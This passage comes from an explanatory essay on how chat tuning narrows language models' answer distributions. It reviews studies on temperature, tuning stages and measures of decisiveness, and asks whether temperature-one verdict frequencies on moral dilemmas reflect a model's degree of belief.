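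The average error was larger after tuning in every model family. But Llama's chat version reproduced the 70/30 split almost exactly, and better than its base version did. All three base models failed on the two more complicated five-option targets, so tuning seems to have made an existing weakness worse.

Mistral's developer describes its chat tuning as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The narrowing also occurs without that training, so the KL-penalty formula can't be the whole explanation.

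The developer of the open model OLMo-2 released a version from each stage of training, so the error can be tracked across stages. The average error was 0.236 for the base model and 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.411 after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and to 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Because each stage started from the result of the one before, the figures do not show how much each method would have added on its own.

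Extra training alone does not seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on a very large amount of text without instructions, and its error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model.

In the table, the base models saw three worked examples and the chat models saw none, which weakens the comparison. Jang and colleagues ran a separate experiment with the same prompt throughout. They added varying fractions of the tuning update, which is the difference between the tuned and base models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average error rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the update to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it. Over the same range, the probability of the model's favourite answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. For OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, the error stayed almost flat for the first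 quarter of the update and then climbed to 0.317.

These experiments are strong evidence that chat tuning caused the narrowing in these models. However, the models are all small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on commercial models such as GPT-4o, because developers do not release the base versions.

### Attempts to repair the distribution

Jang and colleagues estimated that recovering a 70/30 split from GPT-4o's score gap would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's service allows at most 2, and at that setting B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. A higher limit would not help in practice, because raising the temperature flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary, not just A and B. At T = 17, a token that scores 30 points below A would still be about a sixth as likely as A, and there are many thousands of such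 tokens.

In a test on 13 of the survey questions, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 reduced the average error only from 0.490 to 0.463, and changing top-p between 0.5 and 1 made almost no difference. The top-p result is unsurprising because top-p can only remove answers.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested a wider range of temperatures. They asked 12 chat-tuned models for a single random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean, at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. They measured how far the sampled numbers were, on average, from where a perfect sample would put them, as a fraction of the target distribution's width.

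Raising the temperature helped a little but made most answers invalid. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the error fell from 0.246 at T = 1 to 0.209 at T = 3. But at T = 3, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time, and at T = 5 almost no answers were valid. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt after seeing the results, ten of the twelve models had a larger error than they had after extra training. Baldelli and colleagues' explanation, which also follows from the log-odds formula, is that temperature preserves the ranking of tokens at every step, so it cannot favour answers that the model ranks too low.

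This result is compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' success with T = 2.5 in 2022, because they adjusted the probabilities of multiple-choice answers and did not have to generate readable text at that temperature. An experimenter with access to token probabilities can do the same for a one-word moral verdict, but rescaling can't restore the original order of the verdicts if training has reversed it.

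Baldelli and colleagues gave the 12 models extra training on requests for random numbers, using example answers drawn from the correct distributions. The typical error on distributions left out of the training fell by a factor of two to four. The training also made the models' answers to open requests, such as naming a random city, more varied in most cases. But many of the models became worse at arithmetic word problems.

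Training can therefore restore the lost variety, but only if someone specifies a target distribution. A Poisson distribution has a mathematical definition, but for Abe's trolley the developer would first have to decide how often the model ought to answer "permissible".

Changing the wording of a question restores some variety to the answers without any training. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the invented person's description, the average error on the 100 survey questions fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Trivial changes to spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. At least some of the added variation reflects information that the model has, because in two open models the reworded answers also moved closer to the distribution that the same model gave when asked to describe it. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, that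 distance fell from 0.51 to 0.29, while the distance from an even spread was 0.36. The rest of the variation could be mere inconsistency, which would also reduce the error, because any added spread improves a distribution that has collapsed onto one answer.

### How far the results apply to moral questions

None of these four studies compared a base model with its chat-tuned version on moral dilemmas. The MoralChoice survey doesn't allow that comparison either, because all 28 of its models had already had some tuning. Any claim about how chat tuning changes answers to moral questions therefore rests on the mathematics of training and on results from other kinds of question.

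Calibration results carry over least directly to moral questions. Computing expected calibration error requires a right answer for each question, and the dilemmas where moral uncertainty is most interesting have no accepted one. A researcher can compare a model's verdicts with the split among human annotators, but that tests whether the model predicts human opinion, not whether it is appropriately unsure.

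A single temperature is also less likely to work for contested moral questions than for factual ones, because it depends on training having stretched all the log-odds by a similar factor. On a factual question, raters usually favor the answer that was already most common in the original training text, so training mostly strengthens an existing lean. On a contested moral question, a developer may want the model to avoid taking sides, or to follow a policy that many writers of that text would reject. Training could then change which verdicts are more likely, or replace them with refusals.

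Jang and colleagues' survey results come closest to moral questions. They sorted their 100 questions into 36 about facts and 64 about values. When GPT-4o answered as invented people, the average error was 0.46 for both groups, so there is no sign that it reproduces the spread of opinion better on values than on facts. Rewording the questions reduced the error to 0.32 for facts but only to 0.38 for values, which suggests the lost variety may be harder to recover on questions of value. Both groups concern public opinion, though, and a model may behave differently when asked to speak for a survey respondent than when asked for its own verdict.

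The 70/30 experiment is further from an ordinary moral question, because its prompt asks for randomness. GPT-4o's failure to sample on request shows that a model can give 200 identical answers at T = 1 and still be able to state a different distribution. It does not show that GPT-4o holds a hidden 70/30 view on any dilemma. In the version with no percentages, the model gave one answer 200 times although the prompt offered no split to follow. Unanimous answers to a moral question therefore do not necessarily reflect a firm moral judgement.

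Asking a model to describe a distribution, with a question such as "What share of people would call this permissible?", produces a forecast of human opinion and doesn't replace sampling the model's own verdicts. A model could correctly predict a 60/40 split among people and still be sure of its own answer.

An experimenter could test this directly on open models by taking a few hundred dilemmas with one-word verdicts, putting the same worked examples before each, and reading the token probabilities from the base model and the tuned one. Plotting the tuned log-odds against the base log-odds would show whether tuning had scaled them all by the same factor. Suppose three dilemmas have log-odds of 1.4, 0.4 and −0.6 in the base model. If the tuned model gives 3.5, 1.0 and −1.5, tuning has multiplied every value by 2.5, and sampling at T = 2.5 would restore the original frequencies. If the third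 value is +2.0 instead, the tuned model has reversed its verdict on that dilemma, and no temperature will restore the original verdict. Repeating the test on every stage of OLMo-2 would also show whether such reversals come mainly from supervised fine-tuning or from the later stages.

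## Whether temperature-one frequencies are the model's own

Suppose a chat-tuned model calls Abe's act "permissible" in 97% of answers at temperature 1. One researcher may report that the model is nearly sure. Another may say that training exaggerated a slight lean, or that the 97% describes the model's answers under only one set of conditions among many. The researchers are partly answering different questions, because a frequency can accurately describe how a model behaves without being its degree of belief.

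### The argument that they are

A model's weights determine a score for every token, and sampling at T = 1 turns those scores into probabilities without rescaling them. Any other temperature rescales the scores by a number that comes from the experimenter rather than the weights.

Reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. Developers usually sample answers from the model at T = 1, score them, and adjust the weights to make the high-scoring answers more probable. Training therefore shapes the T = 1 distribution directly and changes the distributions at other temperatures only as a side effect.

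One objection is that nothing in a model's weights makes a temperature of 1 special. If a developer doubled every score the model produces, sampling at T = 2 would give exactly the frequencies that T = 1 gave before. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest that the non-arbitrary temperature is the one used in training, and that this is typically 1. On this view, if a developer had divided all the scores by 0.7 during training, 0.7 would be the neutral temperature.

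A more serious objection is that technical constants in chat tuning, such as the weight β of the KL penalty, partly determine how lopsided the frequencies are. But every feature of a model has some cause in its training. A person raised by dogmatic parents may be surer of their moral views than the arguments justify, but the certainty is still theirs. Similarly, a model that answers "permissible" 97% of the time because β was small strongly favours that verdict.

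### The argument that they are not

The comparison with a dogmatic person works for behaviour but less well for confidence, because we expect a person's confidence to respond at least partly to reasons. In the earlier example, raters split 60/40, and lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the frequency of the majority verdict from 88% to 98%. The dilemma, the raters' opinions and the arguments did not change, so the extra ten points are not evidence about Abe's choice.

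Jang and colleagues' results point the same way, since their tuned models could describe distributions that the models could not sample from. Jang and colleagues conclude that the draw survey researchers assume they are making "does not exist". Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, found a similar gap on moral questions. They sampled four models 500 times at T = 1 on each of 144 moral scenarios, and the samples generally matched the spread of human ratings less well than the models' direct estimates of that spread did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's own verdicts need not vary as much as people's do.

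Using the base model does not solve the problem. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a next-token probability of 0.7 estimates how often that token comes next in text and is not a degree of belief. A model could estimate token frequencies perfectly and still give a high probability to a false statement, because false statements can be plausible continuations. The paper adds that reward training sharpens the probabilities without making the answers correspondingly more accurate.

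Anyone who rejects T = 1 frequencies has to say where else the model's uncertainty can be found. A base model's split between answers reflects the people who wrote its training text, and a model that describes a distribution of answers is usually predicting what people think. Researchers have also trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and Keeling and Street report that probes do better than chance. But training a probe requires statements whose truth is already known, which rules out most of the dilemmas that a study of moral uncertainty would include.

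### The argument that no setting is privileged

Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 93°C at 2,000 metres. Scientists report a curve or agree on a standard pressure, without treating any one value as the water's own boiling point. A verdict frequency could likewise be a fact about a model under stated conditions, with T = 1 as a convenient standard.

Huang's study comes close to this view by counting the model version, the request settings, the amount of reasoning and the date as parts of the system it measured. The same model can give different frequencies when any of these changes, and no combination obviously gives the model's real frequencies.

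When a single token settles the verdict, the log-odds at T = 1 determine the verdict's frequency at every other temperature, so a researcher can report the whole curve without further measurement. Changing the temperature doesn't change the leading verdict or the ratio between the log-odds on different dilemmas. If a model has log-odds of 2.0 on a clear dilemma and 0.5 on a hard one at T = 1, the ratio is four at every temperature. A researcher can therefore say that the model has a stronger leaning on the clear dilemma without having to justify a choice of temperature.

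When answers include reasoning, the most common verdict can change with temperature, so the researcher has to sample at each setting. On the newest hosted models, the researcher has to vary the reasoning effort instead, because the companies fix the temperature.

Bonagiri and colleagues call moral consistency an intrinsic property of a model, independent of sampling settings. This suggests a different test, in which a property is the model's own if it doesn't change with those settings. By that test, the most likely verdict on a one-token question is the model's own, but its exact frequency is not.

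A curve of answer frequencies across temperatures does not show how unsure the model is. Reporting frequencies at the settings users encounter has a clearer purpose, since it shows how often people get each piece of advice. But a company that lowered its default temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change those frequencies without changing the model's views.

### Frequency and degree of belief

A model with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.7 that Abe is permitted to turn the trolley could produce several verdict frequencies, depending on how it turns belief into answers. It might answer "permissible" 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching, or it might give its best guess every time, as most people would.

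One formula covers both cases:

log-odds of answering A = k × log-odds of the credence in A

If a model chooses between two verdicts with probabilities proportional to its credences raised to the power k, then with k = 1 the frequency of a verdict equals the model's credence in it. As k grows, the model comes closer to always giving its best guess. With k = 3, a credence of 0.7 produces the verdict 93% of the time, so an experimenter who sees 93% cannot tell whether the model has a credence of 0.93 and k = 1 or a credence of 0.7 and k = 3. When one token settles the verdict, sampling at temperature T has the same effect as dividing k by T, so sampling the k = 1 model at T = 1/3 would also turn 70% into 93%.

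The type of training makes one value of k more likely than another. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that A is the answer a grader will accept, and it gives A with frequency f. If it earns one point for an accepted answer and nothing otherwise, its expected score is

0.7f + 0.3(1 − f) = 0.3 + 0.4f

Matching (f = 0.7) earns 0.58 points on average, while always answering A earns 0.70, so this kind of reward training pushes the model away from matching and towards always giving its best guess. The log loss in pretraining pushes it towards matching. A chat-tuned model has had both kinds of training, so there is little reason to assume that k = 1.

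An even split is just as ambiguous. The model may rate the two acts equally good and pick at random, or it may have no stable comparison between them. It may also reach a firm conclusion in every answer, but by different arguments that favor different acts.

Philosophers distinguish a tie from an unsettled comparison by making one option slightly better. Someone who thinks two jobs are exactly tied should take whichever one comes with an extra £100, while someone who can't compare them will usually still hesitate. An experimenter could test a model the same way by adding a sixth person to the five whom Abe can save. If the model had judged the original case an exact tie, its frequency of "permissible" should rise well above 50%. If the frequency hardly changes, the model probably hadn't settled the comparison.

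### Keeling and Street on inferring credence from repeated answers

Keeling and Street question whether the usual experiments can reveal a model's credences. They argue that researchers who report a model's confidence generally mean it literally, as the same kind of mental state as human confidence. They find it plausible that models have such states but think the evidence is inconclusive. Their doubts about the experiments apply even if models do have these states.

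In a factual example that Keeling and Street discuss, a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 separate trials, and a researcher might infer that it is about 95% confident. Keeling and Street object that any credences would have to be in the model's weights, while the frequencies also depend on settings that the user chooses. For example, a top-p close to zero would produce near-total agreement whatever the model's confidence. Frequencies at arbitrary settings therefore cannot be a reliable sign of credence.

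They accept that T = 1 with top-p at 1 avoids this distortion, because those settings reproduce the distribution that the model learned in training. But they say we still lack a reason to think that the distribution of answers carries information about credence. They allow that someone may supply one, and advise caution until then.

Keeling and Street defend the training temperature, T = 1, on the grounds that training corrected the model's estimates of which token comes next. That describes pretraining well, but reinforcement learning rewards answers without checking the probabilities against anything. After chat tuning, the T = 1 probabilities are still what training produced, but they are no longer the corrected estimates that the argument depends on.

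Token probabilities do not avoid the problem either, because a credence is about a proposition and a probability is about a token. Keeling and Street consider three rules for converting one into the other:

- The credence equals the probability of "Yes". This fails because "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes.
- The credence equals the total probability of all the words that mean yes. This fails because some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens, so the totals for yes and no do not add up to 1.
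- The credence equals the total for yes divided by the totals for yes and no together. This leaves out words such as "probably" and "unsure", which express real attitudes to the question.

The measured frequencies also depend on how answers are sorted into verdicts. Suppose a model answers "yes" 40% of the time, "probably" 42% and "no" 18%. Dropping the "probably" answers gives a frequency of 69% for yes, and counting them as yes gives 82%. Neither figure reflects the doubt that "probably" expresses. Allowing only "yes" or "no" hides the problem, since the model can't then answer "probably".

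Equivalent wordings can also produce different probabilities, and choosing one of them to measure credence would be arbitrary. Averaging over wordings, as Scherrer and colleagues do, is an obvious response. Keeling and Street mention a similar technique in a footnote, but point out that it too would need a theoretical reason to believe that the average reflects the model's credences.

Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, argue that suitably trained language models hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally when they get new evidence. They tested models that they had pretrained on specially designed artificial texts, so the result does not show that commercial chat models have such beliefs. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask the more basic question of whether norms of coherence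 apply to language models at all.

One practical test is whether the frequencies are coherent across questions. Frequencies from a single question always add up to 100%, so an experimenter has to ask "Is it permissible?" and "Is it wrong?" in separate conversations. If the model says yes 70% of the time to the first question and 60% of the time to the second, no single credence fits both. The models Huang tested often failed a similar test when asked whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. That counts against reading either frequency alone as a credence, though an average over both forms might still be informative.

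### Huang's measure of decisiveness

Huang's study makes it possible to compare a model's frequencies with a separate measure of its view, the stance θ, which runs from −1 to 1 and comes from the model's ratings of the two courses. To link the two, Huang fitted the models' yes/no answers with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. The probabilities p₊ and p₋ are the model's chances of favouring the same course under two versions of a question, such as one where "yes" favours it and one where "no" does. The framing offset m is how far the version of the question pushes the answer, in the same units as the stance. The width s determines how quickly the frequency moves from 0 to 1 as the stance changes. Huang calls s decisiveness, although a smaller s means a more decisive model.

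With no framing offset, the frequency depends only on θ/s:

| Width s | Stance 0.1 | Stance 0.3 | Stance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 95% | practically 100% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 73% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 58% | 71% |

A stance of 0.3 gives a frequency of 95% in a model with width s = 0.1 and 58% in a model with s = 0.9. Huang's fitted widths ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every call used T = 1. Two models with the same stance on a dilemma can therefore give very different frequencies, so frequencies alone cannot show which model holds the stronger view.

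The framing offset changes the frequency most near a tie. For a model with s = 0.3 and m = 0.3, the frequency at a stance of zero is 73% under one version of the question and 27% under the other. At a stance of 0.8, the same offset gives 98% and 84%, a much smaller gap. So a model can look unaffected by wording because the test dilemmas were easy for it.

Huang found both situations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, but its fitted offset for the answer word was only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.09). Gemini 3 Flash also showed little overall effect, but it was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that two sizeable offsets cancelled each other out.

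Reasoning changes m and s together, so a smaller offset m can be misleading. For Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the fitted offset by 59% but made the model's answers at a tie no steadier between the two versions of the question. A framing shifts the log-odds by m/s, and that ratio went from −1.11 to −1.21. On a dilemma that the model rated as an exact tie, the two versions would have given about 25% and 75% without reasoning, and 23% and 77% with it.

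A stance measures how much more acceptable the model rates one course than the other, so it also differs from a credence. Someone can be completely confident about a small difference, for example that a £101 prize is better than a £100 prize. A model with s = 0.03 might likewise be certain about small moral differences, while a model with s = 0.9 might be unsure about large ones. The fit describes how strongly a verdict follows from the model's ratings, but not how confident the model is in those ratings.

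### Separating decisiveness from temperature

The width s resembles a temperature because both divide the log-odds. If a single token determines the answer and the raw log-odds are θ/s, sampling at temperature T makes them θ/(sT). For the same θ, a model with s = 0.3 sampled at T = 1 would have the same answer probabilities as a model with s = 0.6 sampled at T = 0.5. An experimenter who sees only the answers of a commercial model cannot rule out that s reflects a hidden sampling setting.

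Huang checked this on two open models whose token scores are available, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. The check splits the path from stance to answer into two steps. First, the stance produces a gap between the scores of the answer tokens, and s is the scale of this step. Then sampling turns the gap into an answer, and temperature is the scale.

Huang measured the sampling step by comparing the log-odds in the models' answers with the log-odds calculated from their scores. If sampling at T = 1 works as the softmax formula describes, plotting one against the other should give a line with a slope of 1. Nemotron's effective temperature was 1.00 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.02). Qwen's slope was 1.11, which implies an effective temperature of 0.90.

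The same models had s values of about 0.30 and 0.27, far from their effective temperatures. When Huang turned on reasoning, s fell to 0.13 for Nemotron and 0.15 for Qwen, although the way answers were read from the scores did not change. Huang concludes that s comes from how a model turns its judgement into a verdict, not from the sampler.

This is good evidence that the differences in s are not caused just by unnoticed temperature settings, at least in these two models. The evidence does not cover the ten commercial models in the main study, whose scores Huang could not read. Qwen's effective temperature of 0.90 is also slightly below 1 for unexplained reasons, since the interval for its slope (1.08 to 1.14) excludes 1.

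The stance is a weak point because it comes from the model's own ratings. If a model used only the middle half of the scale, its stances and the fitted s would both be half as large, even though its verdicts were the same. In the main study, the distance between the lowest and highest stance ranged from 1.35 to 1.98 across configurations. Differences of that size could change s by a factor of about 1.5, but they could not produce the thirtyfold range that Huang found.

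Errors in the stance have the opposite effect on s, since they blur the fitted curve and make the transition look wider. Without reasoning, Nemotron's stances were bunched together and agreed poorly with those of the other models. Reasoning improved both their spread and agreement, so part of the drop in Nemotron's s may come from better ratings rather than greater decisiveness.

The main fits also rest on only 18 dilemmas, and mostly on those nearest a tie. They assume that the curve is logistic, that the two versions of a question have equal and opposite framing effects, and that a model with a stance of zero and no framing offset would split evenly. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was 0.03 and almost every answer was unanimous, so it is hard to estimate from these data how much framing affects it. Huang also warns that several fits are reliable only for the direction of an effect.

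The check leaves the effect of training open. The KL-penalty formula divides the raters' reward difference by β, so a smaller β could produce a smaller s, just as a lower temperature would. Huang did not compare base and tuned versions. The argument that T = 1 frequencies are the model's own because s is in the weights, and the argument that they are not because a training constant may have put it there, can both be right.

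### Evidence that would favour each answer

One way to test whether frequencies express credence is to check whether the model keeps its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes (2024) used this as one measure of confidence in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*. An experimenter could do the same with moral verdicts. For example, if a model answers "permissible" 70% of the time and "wrong" 30%, the experimenter could ask it to reconsider each answer and compare the results with those frequencies.

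| What the model does when asked to reconsider | Keeps "permissible" | Keeps "wrong" | "Permissible" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a fresh answer | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Corrects slips from its best guess | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |
| Defends whatever it answered | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 70% |

If the model corrects nearly all of its "wrong" answers when asked to reconsider them, the 30% was noise around a settled view, and the frequency understated its confidence. If it defends every answer, it probably settles the question afresh in each sample. That pattern is compatible with a credence of 0.7, but a program with no beliefs that flipped a weighted coin would produce it too. A model may also give up a verdict only because it takes the request as a sign of disapproval, so the experimenter should include some clear-cut cases as a control.

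It would also count in favour of T = 1 if its frequencies predicted which verdicts survive edits to the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found such a link between the entropy of verdicts and how often they flipped, but part of it was mechanical.

A second comparison is between the frequencies and the model's stated confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) uses one prompt that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, and another that asks only for the guess. It takes token probabilities and repeated samples from the second. A difference between stated confidence and frequency could then come from the prompts, because asking for a probability may change the guess. A moral version should record both the verdict and the probability in every answer, and check whether asking for the probability changes the verdict frequencies.

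Stated confidence is hard to interpret on moral questions. Dillion and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate a scenario and then to say how confident they were in the rating. The models' estimates of their own error were poorly calibrated, although the models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree. Error here means distance from the average human rating, so the result does not show that the models misjudged their own uncertainty. If stated confidence closely matched T = 1 frequencies, that would be only modest evidence that the frequencies are the model's own, because chat tuning could have taught the model both.

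Choices in other tasks would be stronger evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' stated probabilities predict their actions when the same decision is framed in different ways. For each framing, the researchers fitted a curve relating the model's degree of belief to its chance of acting, and found the degree of belief at which that chance is one half. More capable models followed their instructions more closely. Even so, the weaker models' actions varied systematically across framings, in a way that a single underlying degree of belief could explain. The researchers suggest that the models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities.

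This partly supplies the positive reason that Keeling and Street found missing, though for stated probabilities and not for frequencies. It also fits a different idea of credence, held by some decision theorists, who define credences by the choices they would explain. On that definition, consistent choices are enough to establish that a model has credences. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean a real mental state that causes the choices, so consistent choices are only evidence of it.

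An experimenter could adapt the method to verdict frequencies by giving the model a rule such as "Advise Abe to turn the trolley only if you are at least 80% confident that it is permissible" and varying the percentage. Suppose the model answers "permissible" 97% of the time at T = 1 but stops advising Abe to turn the trolley once the threshold passes 70%. Its choices then fit a credence of about 0.7, which the T = 1 frequency overstates. If it keeps advising him to turn the trolley up to a threshold of about 97%, the frequency and the choices agree.

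Running this test on a few hundred dilemmas with one-word verdicts would show which temperature makes the frequencies agree best with the choices. If the best temperature were near 1 for most models, that would support the view that T = 1 frequencies are the model's own, as a measure of belief as well as behaviour. If tuned models needed a higher temperature but their base versions did not, chat tuning would have exaggerated their confidence, and one correction per model might fix this. If the best temperature varied between dilemmas or changed with the wording of the rule, no single setting could be called the model's own. The test would work best on capable open models, because weaker models may not follow the rule and many commercial services do not provide token probabilities.
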